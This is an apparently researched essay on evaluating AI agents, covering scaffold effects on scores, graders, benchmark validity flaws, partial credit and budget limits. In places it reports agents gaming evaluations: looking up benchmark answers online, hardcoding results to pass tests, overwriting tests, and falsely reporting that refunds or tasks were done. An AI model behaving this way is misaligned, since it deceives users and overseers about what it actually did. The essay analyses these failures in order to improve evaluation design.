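Kapoor and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort each, and in 21 of 36 comparisons the higher level gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract overstates this when it describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", since the 21 include ties. Even if none were ties, a fair coin would come up heads at least 21 times in 36 tosses about a fifth of the time. The result is good evidence that more reasoning doesn't always help these agents, but it only weakly suggests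 that more reasoning hurts them.

Paying more didn't reliably help either. The most expensive model was on the Pareto frontier (the set of agents with the best accuracy for a given budget) in only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it in seven, GPT-5 and o4-mini at low effort in four each, and DeepSeek R1 in none. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, o4-mini matched GPT-5's score of 30% at about a fifth of the cost. Kapoor and colleagues corrected the 30% figure from 27% in the earlier version.

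These rankings depend on prices, which change quickly. The price of o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. When Kapoor and colleagues counted tokens instead of dollars, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks rather than one. A configuration record should include token counts as well as dollar costs, so that readers can recalculate the costs when prices change.

### What HAL's logs added

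Kapoor and colleagues searched the logs of 1,634 runs from three benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses language models to find described behaviors, and checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand. Some agents looked up the benchmark's answers online, and others wrote plausible results into their code to pass the tests. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. On two of the benchmarks, the final answer broke an explicit instruction in more than 60% of failed tasks.

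Using Docent to analyze the logs, the team also found a fault in the official scaffold for the airline version of τ-bench. The worked examples it shows the model included real tasks from the test. The team had to discard its runs with this scaffold, which had cost about $1,000. Pinning the official version and publishing its name would have made the result repeatable but still wrong, so it's worth publishing the prompts in full.

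Runs in which the agent fixed a failed tool call or a missed instruction were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed. Runs in which it checked its work, for example by writing a test, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. Differences in task difficulty could also produce this pattern, so teaching agents to correct themselves might not raise success rates by similar amounts.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of 100 runs on easy tasks and 20% of 100 runs on hard ones. Every run contains an error, which the agent fixes in 90 of the easy runs and 10 of the hard ones, and the fix has no effect on the outcome. Of the 100 runs with a fix, 74 succeed (72 easy and 2 hard). Of the 100 runs without one, 26 succeed (8 easy and 18 hard). The runs with a fix succeed nearly three times as often only because more of them are on easy tasks.

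Self-correction probably helps, since an agent that never fixes a broken refund call can't issue the refund, but HAL can't measure how much it helps. Kapoor and colleagues say that to establish cause, they would have had to save the state at each failure, correct the error and replay the rest of the run, which they couldn't afford.

### Does a common scaffold isolate the model?

HAL's design assumed that one scaffold can serve many models and that differences in score then reflect the models. The team later called this assumption "loose coupling". Using the same scaffold for every model follows the usual logic of a controlled experiment, and it also stops a lab from winning through engineering that its competitors don't have.

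The assumption can be written down. Let S(m, s) be the score of model m in scaffold s. The advantage of model A over model B in scaffold s is

D(s) = S(A, s) − S(B, s).

A common scaffold isolates the models if D(s) is about the same for every reasonable choice of s. The scaffold may then raise or lower all the scores, but it doesn't change which model is better or by how much.

On CORE-Bench Hard, D(s) changed drastically. In late 2025, HAL reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in HAL's own scaffold, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the HAL team that the model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. The team confirmed this within days and published the results in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

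| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 ranks first in CORE-Agent but last in Claude Code. Opus 4.5 scores 9 points lower than Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent and 36 points higher in Claude Code, so changing the scaffold shifted the difference between them by about 44 points. Someone who relied on CORE-Agent, the common scaffold, would have concluded that Anthropic's newer model was worse at reproducing research.

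Opus 4.5 also cost less to evaluate in Claude Code, so higher spending doesn't explain the gain. Princeton University's *Claude Code* page lists $87 for the evaluation, compared with $169 for CORE-Agent on Princeton's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page. Testing at high reasoning effort would not have revealed the problem either, since Princeton's *Claude Opus 4.5 High (November 2025)* page lists the same 42% score in CORE-Agent.

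The team then corrected grading errors by hand, which raised the 78% to 95%, and declared the benchmark solved. The 42% is still comparable with the 78%, not the 95%, because the original grader produced both.

The team wasn't sure why the scaffold made such a difference. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. A fairly cheap way to test the second explanation would be to remove those instructions and run Opus 4.5 again. If the score stayed near 42%, that explanation would look much weaker.

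### ARC-AGI-3 and the cost of forgetting

ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize, is a more recent example with a clearer cause. The benchmark puts agents into unfamiliar turn-based games without telling them the rules or the goal, and scores how efficiently they act compared with people. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026), but Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) points out that it did so only with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

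The two setups differ in how they handle memory. ARC Prize calls them "harnesses", but the parts that differ belong to the scaffold. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model has to decide which notes to carry forward from move to move. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarizes long conversations so that the model can build on its earlier work.

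OpenAI had argued for these changes in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its engineers had noticed that the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each move. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

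OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize found an even larger effect when it ran its own tests of the next model. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives results for both setups at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
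| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The adapted setup also cost less at every effort level. Raising effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score in the standard setup but made almost no difference in the adapted one. Extra reasoning probably helps most when a model has to reconstruct the game on every move. Whether more reasoning helps can therefore depend on the scaffold, which is another reason not to generalize from HAL's 21 of 36.

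ARC Prize defends the standard setup by arguing that it allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI replies that its own settings match how people use its models in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. Both positions are reasonable, but OpenAI's is stronger on the narrower question of isolating the model, because discarding hidden reasoning handicaps a model that depends on it more than it handicaps one that writes everything in its notes.

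Even a minimal interface may not be neutral. After OpenAI's July post, ARC Prize said leaving out provider-specific settings kept comparisons fair. According to The Decoder, the disagreement was over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface with fewer features.

The standard setup is still useful for comparing models that score near the maximum in the adapted setup. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 99.9% and 100% in the adapted setup, but 62.7% and 70.3% in the standard one. The newer model is apparently better at something, perhaps at choosing what to write down, but the adapted setup is too easy to show the difference.

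### Reporting both

After the GPT-6 Astra results, ARC Prize decided to publish both scores for future models and label each one, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now defines the two setups. More generally, an evaluator can report results from a common configuration, identical for every model, and from a best-effort configuration, tuned for each model. The common configuration compares models under the same conditions. The best-effort configuration estimates what each model can do when its developers or users set it up well, which is usually closer to what a buyer or a safety tester wants to know.

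Scores have to be reported with the setup that produced them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence based on GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9%. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8%, that looks like a gain of 92 points. With the standard setup for both models, the gain is 55 points, assuming that the setup itself didn't change in between. This is still enormous progress, but more than a third of the apparent gain came from comparing scores from different setups.

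If one lab spends a month on its scaffold and a volunteer spends an afternoon on the competitor's, the difference in their best-effort scores mostly reflects the difference in work. The HAL team points out that model developers have a lasting advantage because they can train a model to suit their own scaffold. Evaluators can limit the problem by giving each model the same tuning budget and inviting its developer to submit a configuration. They should also choose the configuration on practice tasks and score it on different ones, because the highest score among ten scaffolds is partly due to luck.

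"Best effort" can also mean different things within one company's products. On MBABench 2.0, a test of building financial models in spreadsheets, OpenAI's Astra scored 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.9% in Claude Code, according to a ranking on the page for Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*. Astra's score is therefore either double Fable's or equal to it, depending on which OpenAI product the buyer has. The online shop would do best to use both kinds of published score to choose candidates, then test those in the scaffold it will deploy.

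A leaderboard can easily list most of the configuration details needed for a fair comparison. Snorkel AI's ranking of coding agents by how well their code holds up over repeated changes gives the model, scaffold, scaffold version and effort level in every row. GPT-6 Astra in Codex has a strict solve rate of 16.3% at extra-high effort and 14.8% at medium effort, which costs about a third as much. The extra-high result used Codex 0.153.3 and the medium result used 0.159.2, so the differences may not be due to effort alone.

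## Scoring task completion

A grader can score two agents wrongly even when they run in identical sandboxes with pinned configurations. It can base the score on the final state of the environment, the agent's final answer, the steps the agent took, the results of tests on code the agent wrote, or the opinion of a model or person. Each method misses some errors that another would catch, so a good grader usually combines several.

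### Final state

A state check, like the one in τ-bench, needs a correct final state to compare against. The evaluator can compute that state by replaying the required actions on a fresh copy of the environment, as the UK AI Security Institute's version of τ²-bench (the 2025 successor to τ-bench) does for most banking tasks.

For ticket 902, a state check catches both failed runs but misses the skipped photo. The check also has to cover the shop's other records. If an agent refunds order 4417 by mistake and then refunds the correct order, 4471, it would pass a grader that looks up only 4471. The safest method is to compare the whole database before and after the run and allow only the expected differences. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that τ-bench checks the whole database but WebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark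 of desktop computer tasks, check only the relevant parts. An agent in OSWorld could therefore do extra damage without losing points. Even a full comparison misses effects outside the database, such as an email to the wrong customer, unless the sandbox records those too.

A strict comparison can also reject correct work. One OSWorld task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) explains that an agent can reasonably change the blank line between the paragraphs or leave it alone, so the grader has to accept both. The agent's ticket note in the shop's database would cause the same problem, because agents word notes differently. The grader should require exact matches for order numbers, amounts and statuses, and treat free text separately.

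### Final answer and steps

An answer check compares the agent's last message with a stored answer. It works well for questions with one short answer but grades actions poorly. If the grader for ticket 902 searches the message for "$38" and "refund", then "I could not issue the $38 refund" passes, and so does the false report. Zhu and colleagues recommend handling negation explicitly and preventing agents from passing by listing every possible answer. Requiring an exact match avoids these errors but rejects correct answers in a different format, such as "38 dollars".

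A step check searches the event log for tool calls that the agent had to make or avoid. Requiring the agent to open the photo before issuing the refund catches the run that broke the photo rule, but it doesn't show that the agent used the photo. Step checks become brittle when they prescribe the whole path, because they fail an agent for harmless differences such as reading the order before the policy or repeating a lookup after a timeout. It is better to require only the steps that the policy requires.

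*SABER* (2025) analyzed τ-bench runs and found that each additional deviation in a state-changing step cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% on airline tasks and 87% to 96% on retail tasks, depending on the model. τ-bench defines success mainly by the final database, which only state-changing steps can alter, so a strong link was almost guaranteed. The finding therefore doesn't show that only state-changing steps need checking. The photo is an example of a read-only step that also matters.

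### Unit tests

If the shop asks a coding agent to repair the refund tool so that it accepts the card on file, the grader can run unit tests, which are short programs that check specific behavior. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that SWE-bench uses two sets of tests for each task. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and pass once the problem is fixed. One might check that a refund to the card ending 2206 goes through. The second set consists of regression tests, which pass both before and after the fix. One might check that the tool still rejects an unknown card. Regression tests check that the fix didn't break other behavior, much as the check on unrelated records does for a database.

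Unit tests miss errors in behavior they don't exercise. If no test submits the same refund twice, a patch that pays it twice will pass. Zhu and colleagues describe a case from the charting library seaborn, where the task was to handle missing values in two inputs. The test removed the same rows from both inputs, so it passed a patch that raises an error when only one input has a missing value.

Tests can also require things that the task never mentioned. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. In 35.5% of them, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never named, so a working solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the task didn't specify. Including those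 with other problems, 59.4% of the tasks were flawed. This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, but the roughly 82 flawed tasks mean that at least 16% of the full 500 are flawed.

### Judgment by a model or a person

Some requirements have no fixed form, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly. A language model can judge these, but the question has to be narrow. A judge that reads only the conversation and answers "Did the agent handle this ticket well?" will probably pass a false report of success, because it reads the same as a true one.

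Model judges also make simple mistakes. A WebArena task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. Zhu and colleagues report that an agent gave times of 45 and 8 minutes, which add up to 53, and the judge accepted them. Ordinary code could have added the two numbers and rejected the answer.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the much harder successor to OSWorld, limits its model judges to yes-or-no checklists. Its developers accept a judge's prompt only if the judge consistently separates correct results from similar-looking wrong ones. Judges contribute 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score on any one task. Their limited role seems about right, since the developers reserve them for things code can't easily check, such as whether an edited image meets its visual requirements.

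People are slower, but they can check whether the grader is right. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) manually checked the grading of all 165 tasks in a smaller version of WebArena. Adding guidance text raised an agent's corrected score from 57 tasks to 63. A few grading errors could reverse a six-task difference, so manual review is worth the effort.

### Task validity and outcome validity

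Zhu and colleagues distinguish two conditions for a trustworthy score:

- **Task validity** means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability that the task is meant to test.
- **Outcome validity** means that a positive grade truly indicates success on the task.

If the shop's photo viewer is broken, no agent can follow the refund policy, so the task is invalid. The outcome check is invalid when the grader passes the response "I could not issue the $38 refund".

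The researchers turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how a benchmark reports its results. They drew on 17 widely used benchmarks, previously reported flaws, and their own experience. They then assessed ten benchmarks in detail, giving one point for each satisfied item and running experiments to measure the flaws they found. Seven of the ten had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting.

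The best-known finding is that an agent returning nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o scored only 35% on the airline tasks. Some airline tasks ask for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and a good agent refuses and leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it passes. Another trivial agent, which outputs all the data it can find, passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

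The silent agent passes 19 of the 50 tasks in the original airline set. An agent that scores 60% might have passed those 19 and only 11 of the other 31, or it might have passed 30 of the other 31 and failed all 19 by giving in to every forbidden request. A business would want to know which, but the score doesn't distinguish them. Repeating the runs doesn't help either, because the silent agent behaves the same way every time and its pass^k is 38% for any k.

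Graders should require a proper refusal to leave evidence. For a fraudulent kettle claim, the grader could require the ticket status "declined" with the correct reason, and a log entry for opening the photo. OSWorld partly does this. About 8% of its tasks are impossible, and Epoch AI notes that the model has to say so. An agent that says nothing therefore fails these tasks, but one that always answers "infeasible" would still pass them. Evaluators should publish the scores of such trivial agents next to the real ones, which takes almost no extra work.

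The study measured errors in several other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | The agent can overwrite the tests | An agent that solves nothing can score 100% |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Random test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | Correctness overstated by 31 points |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unreliable model judge | Performance overstated by 1.4% to 5.2% |
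| OSWorld | Changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 browser tasks | One agent's browser score understated by 28 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | The unit tests are incomplete | 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong |

These effects aren't directly comparable. SWE-Lancer's 100% and τ-bench's 38% are what a cheating or silent agent could score, and an honest agent's score may not be inflated at all. The KernelBench figure is stronger evidence because the researchers ran additional tests on code that an AI system had produced. The OSWorld figure is probably closer to an upper limit, because it matches the share of broken tasks (13 out of 46) and the agent would lose that much only if it had solved all of them.

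The boundary between the two kinds of validity is also unclear. Zhu and colleagues use the silent agent as their main example of poor task validity, but in their detailed assessment they give τ-bench full marks for task validity and deduct the points under outcome validity. Both classifications are reasonable, because the tasks don't require the intended skill and the grader can't distinguish a refusal from silence. The two counts of seven therefore depend partly on how the researchers classified each flaw.

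Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. In one type of attack, the attacker sends a database a command to pause and infers secret information from the delay. The grader counted the attack as successful whenever the pause command appeared in the database log, even if the command had never run. This flaw alone overstated performance by 32.5%.

### Repairs and replacements

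Developers have since repaired or replaced several of the ten benchmarks. τ³-bench, the March 2026 version of Yao and colleagues' benchmark, corrects wrong expected actions, removes ambiguities and tightens the grading. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks in the original airline set. The answer keys for some of the discarded tasks listed the wrong passenger details or required cancellations that the policy forbids.

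WebArena-Verified keeps WebArena's setting but uses deterministic graders and audited tasks and answers, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). *Web$hell* (2026) could not reproduce the full benchmark and used only 789 of the 812 tasks, because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 failed to download.

About ten people spent roughly two months fixing more than 300 reported issues in OSWorld for OSWorld-Verified, although the team had already spent more than 400 hours checking the first release. OSWorld 2.0 then replaced live websites with 31 services that the benchmark hosts itself, so outside changes can't break those tasks. However, Epoch AI warns that OSWorld scores from different dates may not be comparable, because the task instructions keep changing.

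The replacement for SWE-bench Verified has been the least successful. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, partly because of the flawed tests and partly because some of the solutions had appeared in models' training data, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too. An automated pipeline with a final human check marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, while a separate review with five engineers per task marked 249.

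The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had nevertheless reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 points came from broken tasks. Some of those tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes. In others, the agents may have guessed or remembered details that the instructions left out. A broken benchmark can overstate ability on some tasks and understate it on others, and these errors may not cancel out.

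Tasks that no agent can solve are especially suspect. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 tasks for version 2.1, including one whose instructions specified one database language while its tests required another. After these repairs, agents had solved every task in the benchmark at least once.

### ThinkingBox-Bench

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes ThinkingBox-Bench, a benchmark built around side effects, meaning the records an agent leaves behind. It has 507 tasks in retail, auto insurance, travel, banking and consulting. Microsoft ran each of 12 models 20 times on every task. That makes 121,680 runs, far too many for people to grade.

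In one task, a simulated customer wants a quiet hotel room. At the start, the booking has no special requests and the support ticket is open. The customer gives the booking reference only when asked, and the agent can change records only through its tools. After the conversation, the harness collects the records through a separate channel that the agent can't see. The run passes only if the request is on the booking and the ticket is marked as solved with the correct resolution. An agent that says it added the request but didn't will fail.

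The test compares a hash of the final database with a hash of the correct one. A hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice any difference in the data changes it, so the comparison also catches unwanted changes elsewhere in the database. A model judge checks only whether the agent told the customer that the request depends on availability. The graders ignore the order of tool calls, but a test can require or forbid a particular call. The shop's photo rule would need such a check.

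This method can be too strict about wording. Microsoft's sample test checks for the exact text "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines". Unless the booking tool standardizes requests, an agent that wrote "quiet room, not near the elevators or ice machines" would fail even though it made the right request.

GPT-5.4 did best, passing 65.36% of runs, and Mistral-Large-3 did worst with 4.66%. GPT-5.4 succeeded at least once on 91.12% of the tasks but passed all 20 runs on only 25.25%. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the scores are now mainly useful for comparing kinds of failure. On average, a poor final response was the main problem in only 7.9% of failed runs. In the other 92%, a grader that read only the final message would have had to rely on the agent's account of what happened.

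### Lucky passes

A run can also reach the right result through poor work. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) looked for such "Lucky Passes" among coding agents. They collected 2,614 runs by eight models in the OpenHands scaffold on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. On the 47 tasks with at least five passing runs, they classed 122 of the 1,136 passing runs (10.7%) as lucky.

They describe a Lucky Pass as a run with repeated regressions, blind retries, missing verification, or exploring, editing and testing in a confused order. The exact definition is a cutoff on a quality score. For each task, AgentLens merges other passing runs into a branching map of known ways to succeed, and then compares the run with that map. The score is

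q = 0.25 C + 0.25 H + 0.18 S + 0.12 W + 0.10 A + 0.10 O,

where each part ranges from 0 to 100:

- C is how much of the closest known path the run covers.
- H is coherence, which rewards moving from exploring to editing to testing and penalizes backtracking and blind retries.
- S is the share of the expected stages that the run includes.
- W is how similar the order of its stages is to the known path.
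- A is how well its individual steps match the map in content and order.
- O is 100 for a passing run and 0 for a failing one.

A passing run counts as lucky if its score q is below 47 out of 100. Every passing run gets 10 points for the outcome, so a lucky run earned fewer than 37 of the other 90.

The 10.7% depends heavily on this cutoff. The researchers chose it because, in a pilot, a related score best separated passing from failing runs at that value. It doesn't mark a natural boundary between skill and luck. The breakdown includes 15 runs that took a different but valid approach, and calling these lucky seems wrong. Without them, the share is 9.4%. In another 41 runs, the agent made only a partial fix, which passed because the tests had gaps. This is a problem of outcome validity, and these runs would fail under better tests. The largest group, 42 runs, reached a working patch through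 repeated, poorly organized attempts.

The share of passing runs that were lucky also varies a lot by model, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of its runs, but 18.7% of those passes were lucky. This matters to a buyer if testing is expensive or mistakes are hard to undo, because trial and error is much riskier in those cases than in a sandbox. It matters less for a small code change that a person will review anyway.

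### Partial credit

Binary scoring gives a run 1 for complete success and 0 for anything else. Partial scoring divides the task into milestones, or checkpoints, and gives each a weight. If the weights add up to 1, the score for task i is

s_i = Σ_j w_j c_ij,

where w_j is the weight of milestone j and c_ij is 1 if the agent reached it and 0 otherwise. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the corresponding totals for N tasks:

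Partial = 100 × (Σ_i s_i) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with s_i = 1) / N

Partial credit helps most when tasks are so hard that almost every run fails. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and average 27.25 checkpoints. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agent completed 20.6% of the tasks but scored 54.8% with partial credit. On the longest tasks, completion fell almost to zero while partial-credit scores stayed high. Binary scoring would give the same zero to an agent that did nothing and one that missed only a final verification step, so a developer couldn't see whether a new version had improved.

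But a score of 54.8% can overstate how much useful work the agent did. An expense claim with every field filled in correctly is useless to the employee if the agent never submits it. Checkpoints can also give credit for a wrong answer. OSWorld 2.0 gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only the points along the way, a driving route can earn credit.

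Partial credit can even favor a harmful result over a harmless one. Suppose the shop gives its refund agent these milestones and applies them to the two failed runs from ticket 902:

| Milestone | Weight | Honest failure | False report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket and the policy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Open the photo | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Refund $38 on order 4471 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mark the ticket "resolved" | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
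| Send a closing message | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The false report scores higher because the agent gets credit for wrongly closing the ticket.

Suppose two agents each handle ten similar tickets. Agent A completes five cleanly and reports that it failed the other five. Agent B completes four cleanly and falsely reports that it completed the other six.

| Agent | Binary score | Partial score |
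|---|---|---|
| A | 5/10 = 50% | (5 × 1 + 5 × 0.5)/10 = 75% |
| B | 4/10 = 40% | (4 × 1 + 6 × 0.7)/10 = 82% |

Binary scoring ranks A first, and partial scoring ranks B first. The shop should clearly prefer A, because its failures are honest.

The shop could give credit for closing a ticket only if the refund exists. Each false report would then score 0.5, and B would fall to 70%, below A. Under this rule, a false report still scores no worse than an honest failure. A stricter rule would give zero to any run that ends in a false report or another forbidden outcome, which would cut B's score to 40%.

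The stricter rule hides how far the agent got, so the shop should report the number of violations separately. OSWorld 2.0 keeps binary completion as its main measure and adds separate safety reports. This preserves more information than a single combined score, although people who look only at the leaderboard may never read the safety reports.

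## Limits on steps, time and money

A run's score also depends on when the harness stops it. The clean refund in the kettle example took six tool calls. With a cap of five calls, the same agent would have refunded the $38 but left the ticket open. A binary grader would have failed that run, and the milestone scheme would have given it 0.7.

Evaluators need limits because runs cost money and some agents never stop on their own. But with each kind of limit, the evaluation also measures something the evaluator probably didn't intend.

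| Limit | How the harness enforces it | What it also measures |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Counts model calls | How much work the agent packs into one step |
| Tool calls | Counts requests to tools | How the developer divided the work among tools |
| Retries | Counts repeated attempts after an error | How often the tools happen to fail |
| Tokens | Adds up the usage reported for each model call | How often the scaffold resends old text |
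| Wall-clock time | Runs a timer and ends the run when it expires | Server load and hardware speed |
| Money | Multiplies usage by a price list | Current prices and discounts |

Two limits with the same name can be counted differently. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) counts a tool call against the agent's call budget only if the call succeeds, so 50 malformed requests would use none of it. The shop's harness would have ended that run at the twelfth request.

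Token limits vary even more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), counts everything the model reads and writes. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) counts only what the agent writes. The difference is large because a typical scaffold resends the whole conversation with every model call. If each call adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, 50 calls use about 1.3 million input tokens, and 100 calls use about 5 million. Under a limit that includes input, doubling the number of steps uses about four times as many tokens.

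A provider's interface can also affect how many tokens an agent uses. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest budget METR had given any model up to then. The model's interface could not generate several candidate actions in one request, so METR's scaffold used more tokens per action.

The number of steps an agent can take within a time limit depends on how busy the model's servers are. If each step takes 30 seconds, an hour allows 120 steps, but if heavy traffic slows each step to 45 seconds, it allows only 80. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't report how long agents take, because this varies greatly with the provider and setup. A time limit makes most sense when the deployment has a real deadline.

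Buyers care about money, but after a price cut like o3's, the same dollar limit allows five times as many tokens. A dollar limit should also cover spending on things other than the model. When METR (2026) had agents speed up the training of a small language model, the experiments the agents ran made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so a token limit would not have counted most of the spending.

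When retries are limited, success depends partly on how well the agent or scaffold chooses its attempts. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) allowed only one recovery attempt on simulated tasks with injected faults. A scaffold that matched the repair to the fault succeeded in 94.0% of runs, compared with 85.3% for one that simply retried and 88.2% for one that replanned the whole task.

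### Success within a cap

A single success rate hides how the score depends on the limit. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *ToolMisuseBench*, define budgeted success as the share of tasks that an agent solves with at most k tool calls:

S(k) = (1/N) Σ_i 1[task i succeeds and uses at most k calls],

where N is the number of tasks and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks. Agent X solves six, using 8 calls on each. Agent Y solves nine, using 8 calls on each of three tasks and 24 on each of the other six.

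| Cap | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10 calls | 60% | 30% |
| 32 calls | 60% | 90% |

X is better for a business that can afford ten calls per task, and Y is better for one that can afford 32.

The area under the curve combines all the caps into one number. If K is the largest cap and c_i is the number of calls used on task i, the area, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is

A(K) = (1/K) ∫₀ᴷ S(k) dk = (1/N) Σ (1 − c_i/K),

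where the sum covers the tasks solved within K calls. The second form holds because a task solved with c_i calls counts as solved at every cap from c_i up to K. With K = 32, a task solved in 8 calls contributes 0.75 and one solved in 24 contributes 0.25. X's area is 6 × 0.75 / 10 = 0.45, and Y's is (3 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.375. X comes out ahead, although Y solves half again as many tasks.

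If the evaluator extends the axis to 64 calls and neither agent solves anything new, X's area is 0.53 and Y's is 0.64. The ranking by area therefore depends on where the axis ends, so it's better to publish the whole curve.

Sigdel and Baral calculated S(k) at caps of 4, 8, 16 and 32 for three simple rule-based agents, and all three curves were flat at 25%. The agents averaged about three calls per task, so the caps rarely affected them. The result doesn't show how the caps would affect an agent built on a language model.

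Evaluators usually estimate such a curve from one set of long runs by counting how many had succeeded by each point. This takes fewer runs than testing each budget separately, but METR (2026) points out that the two methods give the same results only if the agent's behavior doesn't depend on how much budget it expects to have. An agent that knows it has 10 calls may skip a check it would make if it had 32.

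### Accuracy and cost

The Pareto frontier that HAL used leaves out any agent that another one matches on both accuracy and cost and beats on at least one of them. Suppose four agents have these results:

| Agent | Success rate | Cost per task | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $0.10 | Yes |
| B | 60% | $0.40 | Yes |
| C | 58% | $0.60 | No, because B is cheaper and more accurate |
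| D | 75% | $2.00 | Yes |

C is not on the frontier, and the best choice among the others depends on what a solved task is worth. At $5, B has the highest expected value after costs, at 0.60 × $5 − $0.40 = $2.60 per task. At $20, D is best, at $13. Any fault in the grader also affects the frontier. For example, the silent agent from τ-bench would be on it because it costs almost nothing.

Cost per success is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful runs. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. The 40 successful runs cost $0.50 each, and the 60 failed runs cost $2 each because failing runs often continue until they hit the limit. The total is $140, so the cost per success is $3.50. Averaging only the successful runs would give $0.50, one-seventh of the actual figure.

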